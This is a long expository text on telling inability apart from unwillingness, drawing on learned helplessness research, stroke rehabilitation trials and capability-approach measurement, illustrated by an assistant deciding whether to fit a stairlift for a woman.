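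This is a good reply in the case of deafness, but it depends on a list of capabilities that Barnes could dispute. Her argument is most persuasive when a person knows the alternative well and still prefers her own life, and less so when she rejects an option she has never been able to take.

People can also be content with their bodies without being content with the barriers they face. Few disabled people say they value the stigma and exclusion that come with being disabled. The woman may be happy to live with a bad knee but still dislike being shut out of a room, so an assistant can believe what she says about her knee and still offer a lift.

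### When the answer is "both"

Adaptation undermines many methods for separating ability from willingness, because they assume that changing what people can do doesn't change what they want. If a painter lost interest in her studio because an injury kept her out of it, installing a lift may change both her options and her reward function. Estimates based on her behaviour before the injury would overstate how much she wants to paint today, but they might correctly predict what she would want after a few months with a lift.

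Suppose that after years without going upstairs, she sincerely says she doesn't care for the studio. To judge how strong this evidence is, imagine 1,000 women in similar houses, half of whom can climb their stairs. In each group, 50% would enjoy the studio if they had always had access to it.

The 250 women who can climb and would enjoy the studio use it, which leaves 750 who never visit. Of these, 500 (67%) can't climb. Suppose the assistant asks all 750 whether they are interested, and everyone answers honestly. If wants never adapted to ability, 500 would say no, and half of those would be unable to climb. An honest "no" would lower the probability that a woman can't climb from 67% to 50%.

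But suppose 80% of the women who can't climb and would have enjoyed the studio have lost interest over the years. Then 700 women say no, and 450 of them can't climb, so the probability falls only to 64%. If all of them had lost interest, the probability would stay at 67%, and the assistant would learn nothing about ability by asking.

### What happens after the lift

Now suppose everyone who said no gets a lift. Half of the women who had lost interest regain it and use the studio regularly. Among those who were never interested, 4% also start using it regularly, perhaps because they discover they like it. All these figures are invented.

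| Woman's situation before the lift | Says she has no interest | Later uses the studio | Still doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can climb, never interested | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| Can't climb, never interested | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| Can't climb, lost interest | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 120 | 580 |

If the woman starts to use the studio, the probability that she had lost interest because she couldn't get there rises from 29% to 83%, and the probability that she was unable to climb rises from 64% to 92%. The assistant should conclude that her earlier answer, though honest, poorly predicted what she would want if she could get there. It should also be more cautious about her lack of interest in other things she hasn't been able to do, but it has no new reason to doubt her when she turns down things she has tried.

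Her return doesn't prove that her preference had adapted. The table leaves out women who could climb only in severe pain, and they might also use a lift. She might also have acquired a new taste. Mongin discusses a farmer who works in the city and then goes back to the countryside, perhaps out of habit or because he has tried both lives and knows which he prefers. Her return also doesn't show that she had been unhappy downstairs, since she may not have missed painting.

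If she still doesn't use the studio, the probability that she had lost interest falls to 17%, but the probability that she was unable to climb falls only slightly, to 59%. She may never have liked painting, or her preference may have adapted permanently. She may also want to go up but have stopped trying after past failures, a pattern psychologists call learned helplessness.

The assistant should nevertheless give her refusal more weight than before, because she now has the access she lacked when she first said no. If it kept treating her refusal as adaptation, it would make the mistake Barnes describes, since nothing she said or did could change its mind. Once she has had a fair chance to try the studio and asks for her full staircase back, the assistant should take out the lift.

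## Learned helplessness and unused abilities

People sometimes stop using an ability they still have because they no longer expect that trying will work. *Learned helplessness* is passivity that follows events a person or animal couldn't control and persists when control becomes possible. Psychologists first described it in dogs that didn't escape electric shocks even though they could and had good reason to.

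### Dogs that stopped jumping

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them shocks they could not stop. The next day, they put each dog in a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. On each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began. The dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it began. Otherwise the shock lasted 50 seconds. Eight dogs that had received 64 five-second shocks in the hammock failed to escape on 68 of their 80 trials. Eight dogs with no earlier shocks failed on only 16.

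The passive dogs were physically able to jump. Some jumped the barrier between trials, or at the end of the session to get out of the box. Those jumps show only that they could clear it when there was no shock, but passive dogs also occasionally escaped during a shock and then went back to enduring the next ones.

Stronger shocks didn't reliably make the dogs move either. When Overmier and Seligman raised the current in the box by about 40% for another eight dogs, they failed on 54 of 80 trials, not significantly fewer than the earlier group's 68. The groups were small, so the stronger shock may still have helped a little. The researchers couldn't raise the current much further, because stronger currents often lock a dog's muscles so it can't jump. Such a current would change what the dog can do as well as what it wants, and so violate the exclusion restriction behind Caplan's gun-to-the-head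 test.

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, asked whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control made the dogs passive. Eight dogs in the hammock could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Pressing did nothing for another eight, whose shocks each lasted as long as the first group's average on the same trial. Eight more received no shock in the hammock. A day later, all 24 had ten trials in the box.

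| Experience in the hammock | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Matched shocks they couldn't end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The two shocked groups received the same amount of shock, so the difference between them is good evidence that control matters. However, Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the first group because they never learned to use the panel, and such dogs might have done badly in the box too. One of them escaped normally when tested there 48 hours later, but this is weak reassurance because Overmier and Seligman had found that even dogs given inescapable shocks behave normally after 48 hours.

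Earlier success at escaping also protected dogs. In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape from the box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. They pressed the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did, and they still escaped when they returned to the box.

### A theory and its reversal

Seligman and Maier explained the passivity as learned. An animal controls a shock if some action makes the shock more likely to end. In the hammock, no action changed that likelihood, so the dogs learned that nothing they did mattered. They expected the same in the box and had less reason to try. This learning also made it harder for them to notice that jumping worked.

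A long run of failures could explain why a dog might escape a shock once and then give up again. Suppose a dog starts out treating every success rate for ending a shock as equally likely, then fails 64 times. Bayes' rule puts its estimate of the rate at 1 in 66, or 1.5%. One successful jump raises the estimate only to 2 in 67, or 3%. A dog that reasoned this way would need many successes to change its mind. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, found that repeatedly forcing passive dogs to make the response that ended the shock relieved their failure to escape.

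The theory doesn't easily explain the timing, though. In Overmier and Seligman's last experiment, dogs tested 24 hours after the inescapable shocks failed on 57 of 80 trials, but dogs tested after 48 hours failed on only 18. A belief based on 64 failures shouldn't disappear in a day. The passivity lasted longer in dogs that had also failed in the box. When Seligman and Maier retested their six most passive dogs a week later, five failed on every trial.

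Nearly fifty years later, Maier and Seligman concluded in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) that their original theory "got it backwards". They now think that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. On this account, prolonged stress activates a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus, which releases serotonin and makes the animal passive. When an animal has control, its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets that part of the brainstem.

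The evidence comes mainly from rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes an experiment that silenced part of the prefrontal cortex while rats could control the shocks. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but later they escaped as poorly as rats that had never had control. Activating the same area in rats without control led them to escape well later. The revised theory also explains the timing of the helplessness, because inescapable shock changes the brainstem's serotonin receptors for only a few days.

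These experiments strongly support the new theory in male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but Baratta and colleagues report that control doesn't protect them from later passivity. A rat that can end a shock also knows when it will stop, and *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* cites evidence that unpredictability, rather than lack of control, may cause the harm.

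The revision affects whether a passive animal counts as able. If it stays still because it expects to fail, it is able but mistaken. If its brainstem is suppressing the attempt, it resembles the woman with a phobia of red sweets, who can't make herself reach for one. Correcting its expectations would solve the first problem but might not the second.

### Evidence from people

Researchers soon reported similar effects in people, using loud noise instead of shocks. Hiroto (1974) found that people who had been unable to stop a noise were later worse at escaping one they could stop. The effect was larger in people who generally attribute what happens to them to outside forces, and in people told that the task depended on chance rather than skill. In four experiments, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect also carried over between different kinds of task. Inescapable noise made people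 worse at solving anagrams, and insoluble problems made them worse at escaping noise.

The transfer between tasks makes it unlikely that people had only learned a bad habit with a particular button, but it doesn't show that they believed they were helpless. Someone who has just worked on unsolvable problems might suspect another trick or stop caring about the experiment. She would then be unwilling to try, and her poor score would be weak evidence of what she thinks she can do.

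A laboratory task is also limited evidence about why someone is inactive for years. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, accepted that expecting to have no control is not enough to make someone depressed, and that the original theory did not adequately explain why some people's depression is so general and lasting. Depressed people may underestimate their control. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* cites a study in which they were more likely than others to mistake a task of skill for one of chance. Such a comparison can't show whether the mistake leads to depression or results from it.

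### A belief that prevents its own correction

Whatever causes passivity in dogs and rats, a person can also stop trying because she reasonably infers from past failures that trying won't help. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, modelled helplessness as a *prior*, a belief someone holds before she has evidence about a new situation. The belief concerns the *outcome entropy* of her actions, which is how unpredictable their results are. If she expects high outcome entropy, she expects little influence over what happens. But predictable results don't guarantee influence, since every action might lead to the same result.

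Suppose the woman in the house once had a bad knee and failed every time she tried the stairs. The knee has since recovered, and she would now succeed on 90% of attempts, but she thinks there is only a 20% chance that it has recovered. Reaching the studio is worth 5 to her and each attempt costs 3. She estimates her chance of success at $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so the expected gain from one attempt is

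$$0.18 \times 5 - 3 = -2.1.$$

The true figure is $0.9 \times 5 - 3 = 1.5$, so she would benefit from trying. But given what she believes, it makes sense to stay downstairs, so she never gets the evidence that would change her mind.

She might still try once to find out. If an unrecovered knee always fails, a single success would prove that hers has recovered, and she could then gain 1.5 a day for the rest of the year. Suppose she would give up for good if the first attempt failed. The value of that attempt, counting the following 364 days, is

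$$0.18 \times (5 + 364 \times 1.5) - 3 \approx 96.$$

So a woman who looks a year ahead should try even though she expects to fail. But she may be afraid of falling. If an attempt on an unrecovered knee would end in a fall that cost her 200, the value of trying changes considerably:

| Her confidence that the knee has recovered | Counting today only, no risk of a fall | Counting the whole year, no risk of a fall | Counting the whole year, with the risk of a fall |
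|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.1 | 96 | −64 |
| 50% | −0.75 | 245 | 145 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 394 | 354 |

A cautious woman who is 20% confident that she can climb the stairs can therefore stay downstairs for years without reasoning badly. Her belief is false, but it is a sensible response to her experience. Someone could break the cycle by making an attempt safer, for example by holding her arm on the way up.

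Empowerment doesn't capture her difficulty. Without a stairlift, or some reason to change her mind, she will never go to the studio. Yet an assistant that knew her true success rate would calculate that a lift adds only 0.11 bits of empowerment, because she can already get there on nine tries in ten.

### An arm that can move but stays idle

Rehabilitation clinicians see a similar pattern after a stroke, which often weakens one arm. At first the patient tries to use the weak arm and fails, so she learns to do everything with the other. The weak arm may then recover some movement that she never discovers. The psychologist Edward Taub called this *learned non-use* and first described it in monkeys that had lost sensation in a limb.

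Constraint-induced movement therapy aims to reverse learned non-use. The patient wears a mitt that limits what she can do with her better hand, and practises intensively with the weaker one. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function*, tested the therapy in EXCITE, a randomized trial of 222 people who had had a first stroke three to nine months earlier. All could extend the wrist and some of the fingers of the weak hand by at least 10 degrees, but none used that arm much in daily life.

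The researchers assigned 106 people to the therapy and 116 to usual care, which ranged from no treatment to ordinary physiotherapy. For two weeks, the therapy group aimed to wear the mitt for 90% of their waking hours and trained for up to six hours each weekday. The researchers measured what people could do with the weak arm in the laboratory and how they used it at home. In its classification of functioning, the World Health Organization calls these capacity and performance. Patients did timed tasks in the laboratory, such as lifting a can or turning a key, and rated their use of the arm at home in 30 everyday activities from 0 to 5.

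| Measure of the weak arm | Therapy, start to 12 months | Usual care, start to 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time per laboratory task | 19.3 to 9.3 seconds | 24.0 to 17.7 seconds |
| Amount of use at home | 1.21 to 2.13 | 1.15 to 1.65 |
| Quality of movement at home | 1.26 to 2.23 | 1.18 to 1.66 |

The therapy group's advantage was 34% in time on the laboratory tasks (95% confidence interval 12% to 51%) and 0.43 points in amount of use (0.05 to 0.80). Patients knew which treatment they had received, which could have affected their ratings, but their caregivers reported similar changes. About a quarter of the participants were missing at 12 months. When Wolf and colleagues assumed that they hadn't improved, the advantage in use shrank to 0.33 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

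The trial is good evidence that the therapy helps, but weaker evidence that these patients had an ability they weren't using. Within the first two weeks, patients used the arm more at home and also got faster in the laboratory. Overcoming non-use alone would have increased their use at home without making them faster, so some of the extra use probably came from new ability. Wolf and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the mitt from that of practice, and they acknowledged that equally intensive ordinary care might have worked as well. They did cite studies of people with older strokes which suggest that a therapist's attention and patients' expectations don't explain the benefit.

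Low use at home also doesn't prove that a patient is mistaken about what her weak arm can do. Someone who takes 19 seconds to do a simple task with one hand has a good reason to use the other, even if she knows exactly what the weak hand can do. The mitt on her other hand removes that reason. If she then picks up a cup with her weak hand, she was able to do so before, but she may have avoided using that hand because it was slow rather than because she thought she would fail.

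### Unable, mistaken or uninterested

The woman in the house could be in any of three states that look the same from outside. She may be unable to climb the stairs, able but convinced that she would fail, or able and uninterested in the studio. Suppose a friend asks her what she thinks would happen if she tried, then persuades her to climb once while holding her arm. If she answers honestly, the simplest version of each state predicts a different pattern:

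| Her state | What she expects if she tries | Result of the climb | What she does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | Failure | Failure | Stays downstairs |
| Able but mistaken | Failure | Success | Starts using the studio |
| Able but uninterested | Success | Success | Stays downstairs |

An attempt is the best way to tell whether she is unable or mistaken, because she would give the same answer to her friend's question in either case. If she succeeds while holding her friend's arm, she may be able to climb only with support. An attempt made for some reason other than testing ability can be just as informative, as when the passive dogs jumped the barrier to leave the box.

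To tell whether she had been mistaken about her ability or uninterested in climbing, we need to know what she expected before her successful climb and how she behaved after it. The dogs that escaped once and then gave up again suggest that one success may not change a firm belief. If she stays downstairs after a single climb, she may think she was lucky, but if she does so after ten easy climbs on her own, she is probably uninterested.

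The friend could use either the woman's expectations or the climb to tell whether she is unable or uninterested. A lift would also help, because she would start using it if she wanted to paint but couldn't climb the stairs, and wouldn't if she were uninterested. But she would also use the lift if she wrongly believed she couldn't climb the stairs, so her trips upstairs wouldn't show that she had needed it.

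Rewards for success are a poor way to detect a mistaken belief. A woman who puts her chance of success at 18% will try only if reaching the studio is worth more than $3/0.18 \approx 16.7$, over three times its present value to her, even ignoring the risk of a fall. If she is certain that she will fail, no such reward will persuade her, and an observer who relied on incentives would wrongly conclude that she is unable. Paying her to try, whether or not she succeeds, would work better because the payment's appeal doesn't depend on her believing that she can do it.

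A woman can be in more than one of these states, or move between them. If she spends years wrongly believing she can't reach the studio, she may lose interest in it, as the fox did with the grapes. Climbing the stairs would then correct her belief, but she might still not want to go up again.

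## Measuring what people are able to do from what they achieve

Economists who study poverty often want to know what people are able to do, but most surveys record only what people have achieved. Amartya Sen illustrated the problem with two equally undernourished people, one starving because she has no food and the other fasting although she could eat whenever she chose. They would get the same score in a nutrition survey, but only the first needs food aid.

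Sen's capability approach distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is able to achieve. A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, and her *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings open to her. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food may both be undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could be well nourished. The definition refers to combinations because some functionings compete. A pensioner may be able to afford good food or a warm home but not both, so a list of the things she can do one at a time would make her look better off than she is.

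Sen also proposed *refined functionings*, which describe an achievement together with the alternatives the person gave up. Fasting, as a functioning, then differs from starving because it means going without food when food is available. The woman in the house might be "staying downstairs with the studio open to her" or "staying downstairs with the studio out of reach". These descriptions are accurate, but they don't help measure her capability set, because an observer must already know the set to choose between them.

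### From resources to achievements

A capability set depends on more than resources. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to describe when an AI system benefits its user. They write a person's functionings as

$$b = f(x;\,s,\,c),$$

where $x$ is her resources, $s$ is the relevant conditions of her society, $c$ is her own characteristics, and $f$ is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of all the $b$ she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses available to her.

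The characteristics and social conditions are *conversion factors*, which determine what a person can achieve with given resources. In London and Heidari's example, strong legs let a woman use a two-storey house as safe shelter. If her legs weaken, she may no longer be able to live there safely, although the house hasn't changed. Two women with identical houses and incomes can therefore have different capability sets. A woman could gain access to the studio through a stairlift, which adds to her resources, or a knee operation, which changes her characteristics.

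Most of these quantities don't appear in survey data. Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating Basic Capabilities*, point out that researchers see some of a person's resources and the functionings she achieved, but not the other ways she could have used those resources. Her achievements are only one element of her capability set, and the rest can't be inferred from them alone. Researchers have therefore tried adding assumptions about how achievements depend on capabilities, comparing similar people, and asking people directly.

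### A hidden capability behind several achievements

The first approach treats capability as a *latent variable*, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly but that influences several things they can. Psychologists use the same idea when they estimate intelligence from test scores. Krishnakumar proposed such a model in *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* (2007), and Krishnakumar and Ballon applied one to a 2002 household survey in Bolivia. They estimated two capabilities relating to children, being able to be educated and being able to be adequately sheltered.

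With only one capability, a simplified version of the model has two equations:

$$\theta_i = \beta x_i + e_i, \qquad y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \delta_j w_i + \zeta_{ij}.$$

In the first equation, $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s hidden capability, $x_i$ is a set of outside causes such as social and political conditions, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects her capability. In the second, $y_{ij}$ is her $j$th achievement, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly that achievement depends on capability, $w_i$ is a set of personal characteristics that affect achievement directly, and $\zeta_{ij}$ is everything else that affects it. For a yes-or-no achievement such as literacy, the model assumes that each person has an underlying score and is literate if it is above a threshold.

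The computer chooses values for the unknown numbers so that the correlations predicted by the model match those in the survey as closely as possible. If children who can read also tend to stay in school longer, for example, the model represents the capability as a shared cause of both. The full model also lets capabilities affect one another, since education can make someone more aware of her other opportunities. Krishnakumar and Ballon found that the two capabilities were strongly interdependent in Bolivia.

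Nobody observes real capability sets, so nobody could check these estimates against them. In *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez (2016) therefore simulated a society in which they knew what everyone could do, and in which people differed in their characteristics, capability sets and decisions. They then fitted a latent-variable model to the resulting data and concluded that such models can coherently estimate true capabilities.

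They also compared two ways of scoring a person after fitting the model. A *factor score* uses everything in the model, including what the person achieved. A *linear predictor* uses only the outside causes, so it gives people in the same circumstances the same score. The linear predictor did better, plausibly because it doesn't lower a person's score for her own unusual choices. If a wealthy woman fasts, her factor score for being able to eat well may fall, but her linear predictor stays the same.

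The simulation is useful evidence because Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez kept the program that generated the data separate from the model they were testing. But the result applies to real people only if they choose roughly as the simulated people did. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), which describes a simulation of homelessness policy, notes that there is little in the literature on capabilities about what drives people's choices. It represents capabilities as possible actions and functionings as the actions people take, and it models the choice between actions using needs and values drawn partly from a psychological theory. Under a different theory of values, simulated people with the same capabilities could achieve different things.

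### When a group chooses less

Latent-variable models can make a shared taste look like a shared inability. Suppose that in each of two villages, 80% of adults could attend an evening class, borrow library books and join a reading group. In the first village, 75% of those able to do each activity choose to do it. In the second, where people prefer to play music in the evenings, only 25% do.

| | First village | Second village | Second village, if it had fewer opportunities |
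|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who could do each activity | 80% | 80% | 26.7% |
| Share of those adults who choose to | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Adults who do it | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose a researcher includes the village among the outside causes of capability, $x$, but not among the characteristics that affect achievement directly, $w$. The model will then attribute the whole difference to capability. If the underlying score for each activity follows a bell curve, the model will place the second village about 1.1 standard deviations below the first, although people in both villages can do the same things. A second village that really did have fewer opportunities, as in the last column, would get the same score.

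Leaving the village out of $w$ is an exclusion restriction. It assumes that which village people live in affects what they do only by changing what they can do. If the researcher lets the village affect both $w$ and what people can do, the researcher can't tell from the survey how much of the difference between the villages comes from each.

Measuring more activities doesn't help if the same taste affects them all. Let $t_i$ stand for how much person $i$ likes activities of this kind, and suppose that it raises each achievement in the same proportion as capability does. Leaving out the other characteristics,

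$$y_{ij} = \lambda_j(\theta_i+t_i)+\zeta_{ij}.$$

The data then depend only on the sum $\theta_i+t_i$, so a person with high capability and little interest looks the same as one with low capability and great interest. A researcher could separate capability from interest only with other information, such as a measure of interest that doesn't depend on opportunity.

The linear predictor avoids this error for individuals but not for groups. A woman in the second village who skips the class won't score lower than her neighbours for that reason, but everyone in the village will score too low, including a woman who attends every class.

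Some philosophers and economists would deliberately attribute the whole difference between the villages to circumstances. John Roemer's proposal for equality of opportunity divides people into types by characteristics outside their control, such as their parents' income. It counts the typical effort of a person's type as part of her circumstances, and only her effort relative to others of her type as her own choice. If growing up in the second village discouraged people from studying, this is a reasonable rule for deciding whether they deserve compensation, but it doesn't show that they are unable to attend the class.

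### Falling short of a frontier

Henderson and Follett (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating human capabilities*, draw on a method that economists developed for studying production. Two farms with the same land and labour may harvest different amounts, and *stochastic frontier analysis* estimates the most that a farm could produce with what it has. Applied to capabilities, the frontier is the most a person could achieve with her resources and conversion factors. A basic version is

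$$y_i = F(x_i) + v_i - u_i, \qquad u_i \ge 0.$$

Here $y_i$ is what she achieved and $F(x_i)$ is her frontier. The term $v_i$ is luck and measurement error, which can raise or lower the result. The term $u_i$ is her shortfall, which can only lower it. Researchers usually separate the two by assuming a shape for the distribution of each, such as a symmetrical bell curve for $v_i$ and half of one for $u_i$. If achievements trail off much further below the typical level than above it, they attribute the difference to shortfalls.

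This method improves on treating achievement as a direct measure of capability, because it allows for people achieving less than they could. A woman who could finish a degree but prefers to leave after a year has a large shortfall, and researchers don't have to conclude that she was unable to finish. But the shortfall could also come from a constraint the survey didn't record, such as a sick parent at home.

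The estimated frontier can also be wrong for a whole group. Suppose everyone in both villages could score 10 on a measure of education, and there is no luck or measurement error. People in the first village score between 6 and 10, and people in the second score between 2 and 6. A researcher who estimates a separate frontier for each village will wrongly conclude that nobody in the second could score above 6. A researcher who assumes a common frontier will correctly conclude that they could score 10, but would be wrong to conclude this if a bad road had kept them from the nearest school.

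Such estimates could affect who gets help. In the later paper *Targeting social safety net programs on human capabilities*, Henderson and Follett adapted a flexible statistical method based on decision trees to estimate capabilities, and tried it in simulations and on data from a field experiment in Indonesia. It selected a fundamentally different group of recipients from those chosen by means tests, which use measured or predicted income, or by communities. Henderson and Follett described this group as arguably more disadvantaged. The difference shows that the choice of method matters, but it is weaker evidence that the new group was less able, because nobody had an independent measure of what these people could do.

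### Out of work by choice?

The most detailed attempt to separate choice from constraint in a real population is Burchardt and Le Grand's (2002) study of employment, *Constraint and Opportunity*. Earlier researchers had often counted whatever their data couldn't explain as choice. One method classed a family as poor by choice if its income was below the poverty line but the adults could have earned enough by working full-time, after allowing for ill health and childcare. Burchardt and Le Grand objected that people may face constraints that surveys don't measure, so such methods underestimate disadvantage.

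Burchardt and Le Grand started from the idea that if someone similar to a person in all relevant respects is doing something, then that person could do it too. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. A 34-year-old woman who is out of work resembles many employed women of her age, but fewer of them if she is also disabled and has a baby. Burchardt and Le Grand thought people could reasonably disagree about which of these facts are outside her control, so they added them in layers, beginning with the least controversial.

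They used 1998/9 data from the British Household Panel Survey on 2,798 men aged 16 to 64 and 3,009 women aged 16 to 59. They counted anyone without paid work as non-employed, including students, carers and people who had retired early. For each layer, they estimated every person's probability of having a job, separately for men and women. They provisionally classed a non-employed person as out of work by choice if that person's predicted probability was at least the average for their sex.

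| Factors treated as outside the person's control | Non-employed men classed as out of work by choice | Non-employed women classed as out of work by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age, ethnicity and parents' social class | 35% | 50% |
| Also health | 25% | 47% |
| Also education and past work experience | 20% | 31% |
| Also local unemployment, housing and family | 20% | 25% |

The figures for the two middle layers are approximate because they are calculated from Burchardt and Le Grand's rounded percentages. The first row overstates choice. Of the men classed there as out of work by choice, 43% were disabled, a higher proportion than among those classed as constrained. With all four layers, the figure was 5%, and the men still classed as out of work by choice were better qualified and better off than those classed as constrained.

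Even with every layer included, bad luck can be mistaken for choice. If 100 people each have a 90% chance of being in work, about 10 of them will be out of work, and we can't tell from their characteristics whether they turned jobs down or failed to find any. Burchardt and Le Grand therefore also worked in the opposite direction. They started by assuming that everyone who was out of work was in that position involuntarily, then removed full-time students and people who said they didn't want a job. They kept people who said this if they were disabled, mentally ill or caring for someone for at least 35 hours a week, because these constraints might explain the answer.

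| | High predicted chance of work | Low predicted chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Men: student, or freely doesn't want a job | 8% | 31% |
| Men: everyone else | 9% | 52% |
| Women: student, or freely doesn't want a job | 13% | 29% |
| Women: everyone else | 11% | 47% |

Only 8% of non-employed men and 13% of non-employed women were voluntarily out of work by both methods. About half were involuntarily out of work by both. Another 30% or so had few opportunities and also didn't want a job. Such a person could be a contented student with no work experience or someone who had given up looking.

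The remaining 9% of men and 11% of women seemed to have good prospects but showed no sign of having chosen to be out of work. Burchardt and Le Grand checked whether people in this group were exaggerating their wish to work. Among the men, 66% had looked for a job in the previous four weeks, compared with 26% of men who wanted work but had poor prospects. For women, the figures were 39% and 17%. This suggests that most of the men were sincere, and that bad luck or a hidden constraint had kept many of them out of work.

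Requiring two kinds of evidence is a sensible way to avoid wrongly classing people as out of work by choice. The resulting estimates of 8% and 13%, based on only about 35 men and 100 women, are cautious because they cover only clear cases. The true share of voluntary non-employment could be much higher. The method can also count past unwillingness as present inability. A man who has never wanted a job has little work experience, so the model gives him a low chance of employment and classes him as constrained. He may be constrained now, since employers may no longer hire him, but he lacks experience because he chose not to work. Burchardt and Le Grand acknowledged that they couldn't observe people's disposition to work and that some of their estimates partly reflect it.

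The results also depend on what counts as a high chance of being in work. The cutoff was the average for each sex, about 80% for men and 68% for women, so a man with a 75% chance counted as constrained and a woman with the same chance did not. This makes it hard to interpret the larger share of women classed as out of work by choice.

Comparing similar people can't show that someone is able to do something that nobody like her does. Burchardt and Le Grand noted this weakness but thought it mattered little for employment, because many people of every kind have jobs. It matters more in the studio example. If no woman of the same age with a bad knee used an upstairs studio, the studio wouldn't count as one of the woman's opportunities under their method, even if all these women could climb the stairs but didn't like painting.

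### Asking people what they can do

Researchers can also ask people why they lack something. In a study of British households published in 1985, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked people who lacked something, such as a car or a foreign holiday, whether they didn't want it or couldn't afford it. This single question directly addresses the difference between fasting and starving.

Many later surveys that set out to measure capabilities asked about functionings instead. *Do capability and functioning differ?* gives the example of researchers who used whether someone had been assaulted to measure their capability to avoid bodily harm. This indicator can be wrong in both directions. For example, a woman who has not been assaulted may have avoided it only by never leaving home after dark. OCAP, a family of questionnaires based on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, includes items that ask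 about functionings.

The ICECAP-A questionnaire for adults asks about ability more directly. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* describes its five questions, one each on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each question has four possible answers, and the wording includes phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have". A woman who could live independently but prefers to let her daughter do the shopping should therefore get the top score for autonomy.

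She would get full marks only if she answered the question as written. In *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) asked people in the United Kingdom to think aloud while they answered, to find out how they understood the questions. Most participants understood them, felt able to judge their own capabilities, and gave answers that matched their judgements. Some distinguished what they could do from what they did, as the questionnaire requires, saying for instance that they could be more independent than they were. Others found the idea of capability unintuitive for some areas of life, particularly attachment.

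Attachment may be difficult to measure because it depends on other people. People can't easily say whether they are *able* to have love and friendship except by considering whether they have them. Their answers then measure their functioning, so a contented hermit would give the same answer as someone everybody avoids.

The think-aloud study is better evidence than answers alone because it shows how people arrived at their answers, but it can't show whether they were right about themselves. *Do capability and functioning differ?* notes that some critics doubt people know what they are capable of, and the stroke patients who had stopped using a weak arm give good reason for this doubt. Self-reports can also be distorted when people have adapted to what they can't have.

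Consistent answers don't show that a questionnaire measures what people can do, either. Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, gave people the ICECAP-A questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. Their answers were moderately consistent, though somewhat less so than their answers about health. But someone could give the same answers both times while reporting what she does instead of what she could do, or while wrongly believing that she can't climb stairs.

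Answering also requires people to imagine things they aren't doing, which may be harder for some. *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established whether people with dementia can feasibly report their own capabilities. It describes an exploratory study comparing capability and health questionnaires among 23 people living in the community.

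### Scoring perceived opportunities

Recent work combines direct questions with latent variables. Beadle, Kansiime and Jantsch (2026), in *Operationalizing Sen's capability approach using Bayesian item response theory*, used survey questions about the opportunities people thought they had in four Southeast European countries. *Item response theory* is a way of scoring tests that allows for some questions being harder than others. In the standard version for graded answers, the probability that someone gives answer $k$ or a more positive one is

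$$P(\text{answer} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is her capability, $b_k$ is the capability at which she would have an even chance of answering at least that positively, and $a$ is how sharply her answers change around that point. Beadle and colleagues used a more elaborate version with several related capabilities. They found that Kosovo ranked highest overall but did comparatively poorly on environmental capability, while Moldova scored low overall but did better on the social dimension.

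Asking about opportunities avoids scoring the fasting person as though she were starving. But the answers measure perceived opportunity, and people in different countries may use the response scale differently. Because the formula depends only on the difference $\theta-b_k$, if people in one country need one more unit of capability before they call their opportunities good, they will give the same answers as if they had one unit less and used the scale like everyone else. A researcher who assumes the thresholds are the same everywhere will score that country too low.

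Beadle and colleagues checked their model by comparing its predictions with the answers people gave. This is a good test of whether the model describes the survey, but it can't detect this kind of error because both explanations predict the same answers.

### Capacity and performance

Clinicians can sometimes measure ability by asking a patient to attempt a task, as in the stroke trial, without relying on either achievements or opinions. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, published in 2001, therefore separates *capacity* from *performance*. Capacity is the highest level a person could probably reach in a standard environment, usually without help, and performance is what she does in her actual environment. Clinicians rate each on a scale from no difficulty to complete difficulty.

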